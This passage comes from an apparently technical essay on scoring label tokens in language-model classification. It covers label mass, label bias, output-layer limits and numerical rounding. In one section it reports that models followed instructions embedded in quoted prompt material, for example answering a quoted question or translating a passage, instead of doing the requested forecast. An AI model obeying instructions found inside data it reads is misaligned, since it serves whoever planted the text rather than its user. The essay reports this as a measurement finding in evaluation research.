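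AG News also has a long label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that its four labels average 1.5 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.87, for each of their four main models. These figures are only possible if three labels have one token and the fourth has three. The long one is presumably the science and technology class. Pecher and colleagues call this class "science and technology" when they describe the dataset but "technology" in their instruction prompts, and they do not specify which token they scored. With instruction prompts, this class has the lowest average probability of the four for all six models. If they scored "science", they were looking for a word that was not among the labels in the prompt. The models may also simply favour the other labels.

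### Habitual opening words

Instruction-tuned models often begin their replies in the same way, whatever the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* measured this on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, where replies typically open with "First", "Let" or "To". The most likely first token had an average probability of 0.995 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B, 0.974 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.773 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The base version of Gemma 4 31B spread its probability much more widely. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made a model's most likely opening even more likely as training went on.

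Instruction-tuned Gemma's choice of first token had little to do with whether it could solve the problem. Forcing it to start with its 20th most likely token instead of its first lowered its accuracy only from 96.66% to 96.63%. The same change lowered the base model's accuracy from 70.0% to 55.3%.

These models were writing out solutions, so the figures do not show how much probability the labels would receive in classification. Geuter and colleagues found that when the prompt asks for an option letter, an instruction-tuned model can assign just as high a probability to a letter coming next. But if a model assigns a probability of 0.995 to opening with "The", at most 0.005 is left for all the labels, and this loss affects them all alike.

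A habitual opening can favour one label if it starts with the same token. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes put "A" first as the start of a remark such as "A clever question!". A scorer comparing the letters A to D would have counted that as support for option A. A question quoted in the prompt can also lead the model to put an unrelated answer letter in the scored position.

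## Does a low label probability make the choice random?

Pecher and colleagues argue that minimal prompts give the labels very small probabilities, and that probabilities this small are mostly noise. The scorer would then be comparing what they call "more or less randomly distributed logits", and its choice would reveal little about the text. They conclude only that low values "may lead to effectively random classification decisions", and they mention an exception in their own results. Base LLaMA-3.2 was 82.6% accurate on SST-2 with minimal prompts, although "positive" and "negative" together had an average probability of only 0.008.

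Whether probabilities this small are noise is a separate matter from how small they are, and the argument depends on it.

### The choice depends on a difference

Because the label mass cancels when the scorer compares labels, probabilities of 0.00002 for "positive" and 0.00001 for "negative" give the same answer as 0.6 and 0.3. With two labels, only the sign of the logit gap counts:

d(x) = z(positive|x) − z(negative|x)

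The choice is uninformative only if d(x) is unrelated to the class of the text, and that can happen at any label mass.

Small probabilities therefore support Pecher and colleagues' conclusion only if whatever lowers the mass also makes d(x) unreliable. This is possible, and work on how models generate text gives some reasons to expect it.

### Are very small probabilities noise?

A language model's training loss on each token is −log p, which grows without limit as the probability of the observed token approaches zero. A model therefore does well to keep a little probability on every token, in case it turns up. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

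p(v|x) = λ · p*(v|x) + (1 − λ) · u(v|x)

Here p* is the true distribution of text and u is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the labels got all their probability from u, their values would only reflect the model spreading some probability across the whole vocabulary, and would be about equal. This is the best theoretical support for treating tiny probabilities as noise.

The mixture also limits how large such noise can be. A token that never follows the prompt in real text gets a probability of at most about (1 − λ)/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues suggest 0.8 as an example of the lowest value of λ, which makes the limit about 0.0000016 for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens. The lowest group average that Pecher and colleagues report for LLaMA-3.1 is 0.00002, more than ten times as high. Individual labels may still fall below the limit, and the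 mixture is an idealisation, but it does not support calling a probability of 0.0001 noise.

The mixture is not a good description of much smaller values. The misspaced answer letters that Guo and colleagues scored had a median mass of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ on a Qwen3 model with roughly 150,000 tokens. A uniform background holding just a millionth of the total probability would have given each token about 7 × 10⁻¹², which is far more than the letters received, so the model was not spreading even that small a share evenly across its vocabulary.

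The network's output layer is a second source of error. Llama 3.1 8B computes its 128,256 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so it cannot produce every possible combination of probabilities. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that if a model's log-probabilities are never more than δ too low, its probabilities are never more than 1 − exp(−δ) too high. For δ = 0.001, the excess is at most about 0.001. An error of that size hardly matters for a label with a probability of 0.6, but it could account for all of a label's probability if that probability is 0.00002, and it could reverse the order of two such labels.

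However, this result gives only the maximum error, and the actual error in a small probability may be much lower. Finlayson and colleagues looked at what GPT-2 XL predicts after the word "Taylor". Their method, which uses the structure of the output layer, kept many plausible continuations with low probabilities and rejected some implausible ones with higher probabilities, so no single probability cut-off could have separated the two groups.

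Both papers are about choosing which tokens a model should be allowed to write. Hewitt and colleagues discard tokens whose probability is below a threshold of at most about 0.0009, which would often exclude the AG News labels. They also note that scoring has a different purpose, since ranking texts requires non-zero probabilities even for poor ones. People may never write "positive" after "All in all, the film was", but the logit for that word can still be higher after a favourable review than after an unfavourable one.

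Image classifiers provide direct evidence that very small probabilities can contain useful information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. In their example, one handwritten 2 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 has the reverse. The ratio of the two probabilities shows which digit each 2 resembles more. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, uses a similar example in which a photograph of a dog has a probability of 0.06 of showing a wolf and 10⁻¹⁰ of showing a turtle.

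In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train the small network, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. The small network still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors came from a constant bias against the answer "3", and after Hinton and colleagues raised the logit for "3" by 3.5 for every image, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. The large network's logits already contained the information, but Hinton and colleagues enlarged the small probabilities for training because they would otherwise have had almost no effect on the loss.

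The comparison with label-token scoring has limits. The large network was trained to choose among ten digits, whereas "positive" and "negative" are two of 128,256 tokens, and training doesn't require the model to compare them after a film review. Hinton and colleagues also point out that training hardly constrains very negative logits. When a token does not occur, the loss pushes its logit down in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.00001 gets almost no correction. But a language model also learns about "positive" in contexts where the word is likely, and it can apply some of that where the word is unlikely. Hinton and colleagues conclude that only experiments can settle whether noise or information dominates in very negative logits.

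### What "random" could mean

Label-token scoring involves no random sampling, so the same model and prompt give the same label every time, except when small numerical differences between computers change the result. A critic who calls the choice random could mean any of several faults.

The choice can be random in the sense that it is unrelated to the truth. The logit gap d(x) then has the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews, accuracy is at chance, and no adjustment of the scores can improve it.

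The scorer may instead return the same label for every text. Accuracy on a balanced test set is again at chance, but d(x) may still be higher for favourable reviews. If d(x) ranges from 1 to 2 for unfavourable reviews and from 3 to 4 for favourable ones, the scorer always returns "positive", and moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.5 would classify every review correctly.

Rewording the prompt can also change the choice. For example, "In summary, the film was" and "My feedback to the film is" can produce different labels for the same review. An evaluator who tried only one prompt would then get a result that depended on which prompt they happened to pick, even if accuracy were well above chance for every prompt.

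Pecher and colleagues' results show clear signs that two models each gave a single label to every SST-2 sentence. When they appended many "unknown word" tokens to the prompt, base LLaMA-3.2 scored 50.92% with all ten minimal prompts and all ten instruction prompts. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 with a chat template likewise scored 49.08% with all twenty. These scores match the proportions of positive and negative sentences in the test set, so one model must have answered "positive" throughout and the other "negative".

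Low label mass does not explain these failures. Base LLaMA-3.2 had a label mass of 0.12 with the instruction prompts and the added tokens, about 15 times its mass with plain minimal prompts, which gave 82.6% accuracy. Adding two solved examples per class also raised that model's label mass on SST-2, from 0.008 to 0.16, but lowered its accuracy from 82.6% to 56.6%. The average probability of "positive" rose to more than twice that of "negative", which suggests the examples created or strengthened a preference for one label.

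Accuracy also often varies with the wording of the prompt. With minimal prompts, base LLaMA-3.1's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7 points across the ten SST-2 prompts and 14 points across the MMLU prompts. Two SST-2 prompts with accuracies of 74% and 62% must give different answers for at least 12% of the sentences. The wording therefore affects the answers, but a scorer that ignored the sentences could not reach 74% with any prompt.

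### Accuracy at very low label probabilities

Pecher and colleagues' split of the prompts into those above and below the mean label probability allows a more direct test. These are the results for base LLaMA-3.1:

| Test set and format | Label probability, higher group | Accuracy | Label probability, lower group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, minimal | 0.014 | 74.2% | 0.0027 | 61.8% |
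| SST-2, instruction | 0.31 | 87.0% | 0.056 | 79.0% |
| MMLU, minimal | 0.031 | 52.7% | 0.00024 | 22.4% |
| MMLU, instruction | 0.063 | 57.2% | 0.011 | 56.1% |
| AG News, minimal | 0.00020 | 75.0% | 0.00002 | 65.9% |
| AG News, instruction | 0.10 | 65.7% | 0.015 | 56.2% |

On AG News, the models' choices between very unlikely labels depended strongly on what the articles were about. With minimal prompts, one model classified 65.9% of articles correctly, although the average label probability was 0.00002. Random guessing would average about 25%, and on a test set of 1,000 articles it would score between 22% and 28% about 95% of the time. With instruction prompts, the average label probability was about 5,000 times as high, at 0.10, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 65.7%. The other two models, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaMA-2, had an average label probability of 0.00001 and were correct on 53.5% and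 49.8% of articles.

The result on MMLU was the opposite. Minimal prompts in the lower group had an average label probability of 0.00024, twelve times as high as on AG News, but their accuracy was 22.4%, no better than guessing. The other two models were also at chance in this group, at 24.2% and 22.9%. The warning was justified here, but a threshold on label probability would have been a poor way to find the problem, because any threshold that rejected these MMLU prompts would also have rejected the AG News prompts that worked.

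Base LLaMA-3.1's published MMLU accuracy averaged 43.63% over all ten minimal prompts. This equals 0.7 × 52.72 + 0.3 × 22.43, so the lower-scoring group must have contained three prompts. They may well be the three that end with a line break straight after the question and its options, without a lead-in such as "Answer:" or "I think it is". That could explain the low scores, because a base model could continue after the line break with another question or an explanation, and a capital letter there need not be an answer.

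Accuracy also varied little across the three prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. It was close to the 22.2% that instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 scored on MMLU with every prompt, when a chat template apparently made it return one letter throughout. Base LLaMA-3.1 was probably choosing the same letter for nearly every question. If so, it scored near chance because its label was almost constant, and a different cut-off might have recovered some information. The label shares for individual questions would show whether that was possible.

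### Why label probability predicts accuracy within a format

Pecher and colleagues found that prompts with higher label probabilities tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.337 for LLaMA-2. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for 57%, 28% and 11% of the variation in accuracy, respectively. They do not say whether they pooled the three test sets to calculate the correlations. If they did, some of the relationship may reflect differences between the test sets, since SST-2 has higher label probabilities than AG News and a higher chance accuracy than either of the others.

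The split into higher and lower groups avoids that problem. The higher group was more accurate in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models, three test sets and two formats.

Between formats, higher label probability did not consistently go with higher accuracy. In a comparison of the higher group from each format, the format with the higher label probability was more accurate in four of the nine combinations of model and test set and less accurate in five. Two of the nine differences were smaller than 0.1 points. The largest reversals were on AG News, where base LLaMA-3.2 was 72.3% accurate with minimal prompts that gave the labels an average probability of 0.00012, and 46.7% accurate with instruction prompts that gave them 0.049.

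This is probably because different things raise the label probability in the two cases. Within the minimal format, a topic name follows "The label that best describes this news article is" more naturally than "In this article, it talks about". The first lead-in therefore makes a topic word more likely, and it may also lead the model to use the article to choose one. Label probability and accuracy then rise together because both depend on how clearly the prompt sets up a classification.

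An instruction prompt also includes the label words, and language models often repeat words from the prompt. This can raise the labels' total probability without making the choice between them more accurate. The total is therefore useful for comparing prompts of the same kind on the same task, but it is a poor guide to whether a new kind of prompt is better. Even within one format, it doesn't show how accurate a prompt is.

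### When the model is about to answer a different question

Guo and colleagues studied a case in which low label mass did coincide with a useless score. A model reads a passage from a school reading test and writes a note of at most 32 words. It then answers a multiple-choice question about the passage from the note alone. In a new prompt, it gets the note and the question and forecasts how many of 100 readers given only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The scorer rescales the probabilities of these five numbers to sum to 1 and uses them as weights to average the numbers.

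The prompt quotes the question in full, including its closing line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." The request for a forecast follows. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². When Guo and colleagues let the model generate text, it produced "A", a line break and then "50". It answered the quoted question before making the forecast, but the score used only the first position.

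This was typical. On 120 prompts with notes that Guo and colleagues constructed, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was an answer letter 118 times and never one of the five numbers. Half of the notes came from an unrelated passage, so the model could not have copied an answer from them, but the most likely token was still a letter on 58 of those 60 prompts.

To find the cause, they deleted the line that asked for a letter and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They used 64 questions and one fixed note. On three Qwen3 models, the proportion of questions for which an answer letter was the most likely token fell from at least 95% to zero, and the median probability of the five numbers rose above one half on each model. The proportion fell from 72% to 2% for SmolLM2 and from 47% to 2% for Mistral-7B. For Phi-3 it fell from 98% to 50%, and reached zero only when they also deleted the lettered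 options. When they deleted the options but kept the instruction, a letter was still the most likely token for 67% to 89% of the questions on the Qwen3 models.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the line with other instructions, such as "Translate the passage into French." Six of the seven models did the translation on 22% to 97% of 32 questions, according to a judge model whose labels closely matched those of human readers. The models evidently followed whatever instruction the quoted material contained.

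They then used the AUC to test whether the forecasts could predict which questions the reader got right. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the reader answered correctly gets a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is chance. On 240 passages, the average for the three Qwen3 models was 0.493, with a 95% interval from 0.439 to 0.546. Using shares did not help. The largest share went to "10" for 223, 236 and 187 of the 240 passages on the three models, although the readers were right only about two thirds of the time. The remaining variation in the forecasts did not measurably track whether the readers were right.

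The scores improved when Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with a prefill, the text "Out of 100 such readers, about" followed by a space, so that a number was the natural next token. They kept the model, note, question and scoring rule the same. The median label mass rose above 0.9999 on each Qwen3 model, and the average AUC rose to 0.615 (interval 0.560 to 0.669). The gain for the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, was small enough to be due to chance. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.604.

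Even the improved forecasts had an average squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from forecasting 50% every time. A high label mass was not enough to match the prefill. Deleting the instruction asking for a letter also raised the median mass on the Qwen3 models above 0.9998, but the average AUC was only 0.565.

### Useful scores from a mass of one ten-billionth

In the same paper's test of P(True), the label mass was just as negligible, but the shares were useful. P(True) is an lm-polygraph score equal to the raw probability of "True". The prompt contains a question, the model's own answer, and the verdicts "(A) True" and "(B) False". Guo and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on 500 questions from MMLU and 500 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers.

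"True" or "False" was almost never the most likely next token. On MMLU, the most likely token was usually an answer letter for the quoted question, in many cases C or D, which could not represent either verdict. On TriviaQA, it was nearly always "(A" or "(B", the start of one of the prompt's codes for the verdicts. The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU and 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ on TriviaQA.

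The table shows how well three scores separated the models' correct answers from their wrong ones, as an average AUC over the three models.

| Score | Median label mass | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | at most about 10⁻¹⁰ (MMLU) and 5 × 10⁻⁸ (TriviaQA) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| Share of "True" against "False", at the same position | as above | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| Share of "A" against "B", after a prefill | above 0.999 | 0.632 | 0.868 |

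The raw probability of "True" was useless on average, but the share of "True" was informative on both datasets. The share did about as well as the score after the prefill "The possible answer is (", with differences small enough to be due to chance, even though the prefill raised the label mass from almost nothing to almost one. On TriviaQA, the share had a higher AUC than all 14 of the library's own confidence scores in the comparison, the best of which reached 0.815.

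The raw probability is the product of the mass and the share, and the mass caused the problem. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the share alone had an AUC of 0.674. The mass alone had an AUC of 0.353, meaning it tended to be smaller when the answer was correct, and this lowered the AUC of the raw probability to 0.423. On TriviaQA, the same model's AUC was 0.859 for the share and 0.185 for the raw probability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mass tended to be larger for correct MMLU answers, and the raw probability did slightly better than the share. The mass affects these AUCs because they compare probabilities between different texts, which label-token scoring never does.

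The misspaced answer letters are an even more extreme case, because none of them was ever the model's most likely token. When the note contained the answer, scoring these letters gave the right answer to 97.5% of the questions, compared with 98.3% for the correctly spaced letters. With notes from an unrelated passage, accuracy was 41.7% for the misspaced letters and 45.8% for the correctly spaced ones. The choice between the misspaced letters therefore depended on the content of the note.

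These results suggest that the usefulness of label logits depends on how the labels relate to what the model is about to write. If it is about to write "B" and the scorer looks up " B", both tokens express the same answer, so their logits are likely to rise and fall together. "(A" and "True" also express the same verdict. In the forecast, however, the letter the model is about to write answers the reading question and has no direct connection with how many readers will get it right. This difference does not fully explain the MMLU results. The models were usually about to answer the quoted question, yet the share of "True" had an AUC of 0.660, while the share of "(A" against "(B" at the same position had only 0.563.

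### Failing to answer and choosing wrongly

Guo and colleagues classify their forecast failure with a distinction from Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, who separate a model that does not enter "answer mode" from one that does but picks the wrong answer. They measure the two with differences between logits:

GateGap = highest logit of any label − highest logit of any other token

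ValueGap = logit of the correct label − highest logit of any wrong label

A model that always writes its most likely token will write a label only if GateGap is positive, but label-token scoring is correct whenever ValueGap is positive, whatever GateGap is. Pecher and colleagues' evidence about low label probabilities is mainly about GateGap, while their conclusion is about ValueGap.

Karim and colleagues tested several small models on a memory task. A prompt might assign "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, with hundreds of filler words after each, and then ask for the first value. There were about 50 candidate words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. They report accuracy for the most likely token overall and for the most likely candidate, and the share of errors in which the model's top token was not a candidate.

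In both versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the best candidate was far better than a random guess even when the model's top token was not a candidate. For the base version with 256 filler tokens, the top token was correct in 10.7% of trials and the best candidate in 15.8%. The 5.1-point difference must come from the 31% of trials in which the top token was not a candidate, so the best candidate was correct in about 16% of those. When the top token was a candidate, it was also correct in about 16% of trials. For the instruction-tuned version, the best candidate was correct in 29% of the trials where the top token was not a candidate and 39% of those where it was.

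This is only a rough check. In two of the eight rows that Karim and colleagues report, the best candidate is slightly less accurate than the top token, which should be impossible under their definitions, so small differences in the table are unreliable. A token can also rank below first and still have a substantial probability, which is a milder case than a label with a probability of 0.00001.

The same experiments show that a model can rank a label above every other token even when that label is wrong. Most errors in the harder settings were like this. For Qwen2.5-3B, Karim and colleagues took the trials in which the model was about to write a wrong candidate and trained a linear classifier on the network's final internal state. With 256 filler tokens, the classifier recovered the correct word in 74% of these trials. The final state therefore contained information about the correct word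 that the candidates' logits did not reflect.

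## What besides the text can decide between two unlikely labels?

Factors unrelated to the text can decide which of two labels has the higher logit. The model may favour one label regardless of the text, it may rank rare words badly, or rounding may erase the difference between the two logits. Low label probabilities matter here only because they make some of these errors larger.

### A constant preference for one label

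For a fixed prompt, one can write each label's log-probability as a sum:

log p(ℓ|x) = c(x) + b(ℓ) + t(ℓ, x)

The term c(x) is the same for every label and determines how likely the labels are as a group. The label bias b(ℓ) is a constant preference for one label. The term t(ℓ, x) depends on how well the label fits the text.

Suppose the label bias b favours "positive" by 1.2, and a favourable review raises the gap between the labels by 2 while an unfavourable one lowers it by 2. The gaps are then 3.2 and −0.8, and the scorer gets both reviews right. If the reviews move the gap by only 0.5, the gaps are 1.7 and 0.7, and the scorer labels both reviews "positive". Lowering c(x) would make both labels less likely without changing these answers, so label bias doesn't grow just because the labels are unlikely. It decides the answer when the text has a smaller effect on the gap than b does, which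 may happen more often with prompts that make both labels unnatural.

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias in ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They used two measures:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |average share of ℓ − 1/K|, where the sum runs over the K labels

RSD = standard deviation of the accuracies on each class / overall accuracy

BiasScore averages the shares within each class first, so an unbalanced test set does not count as bias. A model can have a low BiasScore and a high RSD. If it gives "yes" a share of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on every text, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it always answers "yes". Its accuracy is then 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so its RSD is 1 on a balanced test set.

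With two or fewer solved examples in the prompt, every model had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and base models had about 0.9. On a balanced two-class task, an RSD of 0.9 could mean 95% accuracy on one class and 5% on the other. Eight examples reduced the RSD to about 0.4, and adding more lowered it little further. Instruction tuning also lowered the RSD but often raised the BiasScore, probably because the tuned models gave more extreme probabilities.

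The bias also depended on which examples the prompt contained. Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight examples per task with the base version of Llama-2 7B. The best set for each task averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.565 and an RSD of 0.384. The worst averaged 0.355 and 1.083. Low accuracy raises the RSD by definition, which explains part of this relationship. Neither measure uses the label mass, so these results cannot show whether bias increases as labels become less likely.

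*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) later found severe bias even when the label was the model's most likely next word. It tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. One experiment kept the SST-2 sentences and changed only the words that stood for "favourable" and "unfavourable". The prompt had eight solved examples, and half of the 200 test sentences were favourable, so an accurate model would have written each word about half the time. The table shows how often the two ordinary models wrote the favourable word.

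| Label words | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% |
| light / dark | 54% | 51% |
| large / small | 97% | 48% |
| rich / poor | 99% | 50% |
| kind / cruel | 99% | 100% |

Qwen always outputs its most probable token, and for almost every sentence that token was "kind". The label therefore ranked first in the whole vocabulary, yet the answer hardly depended on the sentence.

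The size of the effect may be specific to this set-up. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was only 48% to 52% accurate with "positive" and "negative", whereas Pecher and colleagues measured 95.1% for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B with minimal prompts and two examples per class. The model versions and prompts differ, but the gap is surprisingly large for such similar models.

Much of the preference existed before the models were given any examples. Of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed onto one label, 33 collapsed onto the label that the model already favoured on average without examples. The frequency of the words in ordinary text did not predict the label. In 14 of the collapsed cases, one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, and the model collapsed onto the more common word in seven of them.

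Guo and Yuan also subtracted the average logit gap from every gap in a test set, as some calibration methods do. This balanced the answers in all 45 of the collapsed conditions they tried it on, as expected, because the subtraction makes the gaps average zero. It also restored accuracy in 36 of them, where the gap still depended on the sentence but the constant preference was larger. In the other nine, the gaps contained no usable information about the sentence.

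Ordinary accuracy can fail to distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that guesses. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore uses a minimum score, which is zero for a model that always says "yes" or always says "no". It also cites a 2025 study by Braun, who found that models leaned towards "No" on English questions about legal texts.

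### Two models that gave one answer throughout

In tests by Pecher and colleagues, two models scored exactly 50.92% and 49.08% on SST-2 with every prompt. Of the 872 sentences in the validation set, 444 (50.92%) are positive and 428 (49.08%) are negative, so these are the scores a model would get by giving every sentence the same label. The models were not guessing separately on each sentence. A model that did so would typically vary by about 1.7 points from one prompt to the next, and its chance of getting exactly 444 right with all ten prompts would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

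The model that scored 50.92% was base LLaMA-3.2 with "unknown word" tokens added to the prompt. It had an ordinary, strong label bias. With minimal prompts, its average probability for "positive" was 4.8 times that for "negative", and the label mass was 0.0015. With instruction prompts, the ratio was 2.7 and the label mass was 0.12. The result was the same with both kinds of prompt, even though the label mass was almost eighty times larger with instruction prompts.

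The other model, instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 with a chat template, gave "negative" an average probability of 0.01015 and "positive" 0.00992 with minimal prompts, a logit gap of about 0.02. Such a small preference can decide every case only if the reviews hardly change the gap. In the formula above, this model had almost no t, whereas the first model had a large b. The same model gave each AG News label an average probability of about 0.010 and each MMLU letter about 0.012. It is odd for words as different as "positive", "business" and "C" to be almost equally likely after such different texts, so the chat template or the software may have been at fault.

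### How well do models rank rare words?

A model can also put two unlikely words in the wrong order because it has learned their probabilities badly. One possible cause is the limited size of the output layer, known as the softmax bottleneck. The layer stores a vector w(v) for every token v and computes each logit from the network's final internal state h(x):

z(v|x) = w(v) · h(x)

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each vector, so its full set of logits for any prompt is a combination of at most 4,096 basic patterns. Language may need more patterns than that, and if it does, some probabilities must be wrong.

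For two labels, the formula gives

d(x) = (w(positive) − w(negative)) · h(x)

The gap between two labels' logits depends on a single direction in the internal state h(x), so the output layer can produce any gap. But h(x) also determines the logits of all the other tokens. Training rewards the model mainly for getting the likely tokens right, so the gap between two words that rarely follow the prompt may be less accurate.

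Finlayson and colleagues give an example with three tokens and an internal state of one number. The model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Given the limits of the output layer and a cap on how far the model can underestimate a token's probability, the true probabilities could be 0, 0.70 and 0.30. The model would then give the first token about twice the probability of the third, even though the first never occurs. These probabilities are fairly large, so the bottleneck can put tokens in the wrong order at any level of probability. Only the general bound on the error, described earlier, becomes less useful as probabilities fall.

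Newer evidence suggests that the bottleneck is not the main source of error. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) counted which tokens followed about 84,000 pieces of text in the Pythia models' training data and compared the counts with the models' probabilities. The paper then fitted a table of logits directly to the counts, limited to 2,560 patterns, the same limit as in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table matched the counts far better than any of the models did, including one with 12 billion parameters. On this sample, the models matched the counts much less closely than their output layers allowed, though the limit might matter more over the roughly 300 billion predictions made in training.

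Many of the worst matches between the models' probabilities and the counts were for pieces of text that occurred only once or twice, where the counts themselves are a poor guide. Among common pieces of text, the models did worst on those that many different tokens could follow. For example, the line of code "private String", with the marker before it, occurred 14,151 times, yet the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the counts was 0.79. (This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.) Many words can also follow a minimal prompt such as "All in all, the film was". But the models handled this kind of uncertainty better when the text was longer, and a review provides more context than two words of code. The distance also mostly reflects the likelier tokens, so it does not directly show whether two rare ones are in the right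 order.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, propose that the output layer causes its harm during training. They prove that even a very narrow layer can give the most likely token its correct probability. But training corrections must pass through that layer to reach the rest of the network, and in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models they measured, 95% to 99% of the correction's norm was lost there. Some of what remained was noise spread over the many tokens with small corrections. They also trained a model on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. It learned this easily with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 symbols. These results are a reason to expect models to learn poorly about rare tokens, though Godey and Artzi did not test how well models rank those tokens.

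Experiments in which people complete sentences test the ranking more directly. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished English sentences, for each of which at least 100 people had supplied the next word. They ranked the answers by how many people gave them and compared this with Pythia-2.8B's ranking of the answers' first tokens. The rank correlation was 0.48. If the two rankings were related as those of two jointly normal variables are, the model would put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order as people did.

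Pairs of rare words are probably harder. The model tended to rank popular answers too low, and the earlier *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) found that the much smaller Pythia-160M also ranked rare answers too high. Such errors push common and rare answers closer together. However, the human data are also least reliable for rare words, since the difference between one person in 100 giving a word and two giving it may be due to chance. Larger Pythia models agreed better with people, and even the largest in the comparison is small by current standards.

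Language models also tend to give rare events too little probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared models with artificial target languages whose true probabilities were known, and found that the models underestimated the probability of sequences, more so for rarer ones. The choice between two labels does not change if a model underestimates both by the same factor, but if one label is rarer after a given prompt, the error favours the more common one.

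An evaluator can correct for these errors if they stay the same from text to text, as when a model has a label bias and always ranks "positive" too high relative to "negative". The same correction cannot remove errors that change unpredictably with each review. The sentence-completion studies do not separate these two kinds of error, because they compare different words within one sentence. Estimation error probably does get worse as labels become rarer, but a correlation of 0.48 on all words does not show how often a model will put a particular pair of labels in the wrong order.

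### Rounding, ties and zeros

Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the standard 32-bit format, float32. The common bfloat16 format stores a number's leading digits in only 7 bits, according to *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026). Neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are therefore 2⁴ × 2⁻⁷ = 0.125 apart. Logits of 18.27 and 18.30 both round to 18.25, so the labels tie.

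This rounding can produce a tie only when the true gap is below 0.125, which gives the leading label a share of less than 0.532. If the gaps in a test set were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2, about 2.5% of the texts would tie. With a standard deviation of 0.25, about 20% would. Like label bias, rounding therefore does the most harm when the text has little effect on the gap.

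This rounding can even be finer for an unlikely label. If the most likely token has a logit of 24, a label that is 30,000 times less likely has a logit of about 13.7, and the spacing between 8 and 16 is only 0.0625. The spacing depends on the size of the logit, not on the label's probability, and logit sizes differ between models.

Rounding inside the network can change the logits by more than the final rounding does. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compares two ways of computing attention, the step in which a model combines information from different parts of its input. In float32, every logit agreed to within 0.0001. In bfloat16, the largest change in any logit averaged 2.08, and the most likely token changed for 8.0% of prompts. The gap between two particular labels would usually change less, since 2.08 is the average for the worst-affected token in the whole vocabulary. *Understanding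 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also warns that small numerical differences can change the chosen token when the leading candidates are close. In label-token scoring, they can change the chosen label whenever the labels' logits are close to each other, even if both labels are unlikely.

Running the model again may not reveal that rounding affected its output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small Llama-style chat model always reproduced its bfloat16 output, but often wrote something different in float16, another 16-bit format. Using float32 arithmetic with the same bfloat16 weights changed the output about as often, so rounding caused the differences, not random variation between runs.

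Rounding label probabilities to float16 causes larger relative errors when the probabilities are very small. Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but covers a much narrower range, and its smallest positive value is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Any probability below half of that rounds to zero. Just above the limit, float16 can represent only multiples of 6 × 10⁻⁸, so probabilities of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ both become 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the labels tie even though one is 40% more likely than the other. If every label's probability rounds to zero, software that breaks ties by position returns the first label in the list, whatever the text.

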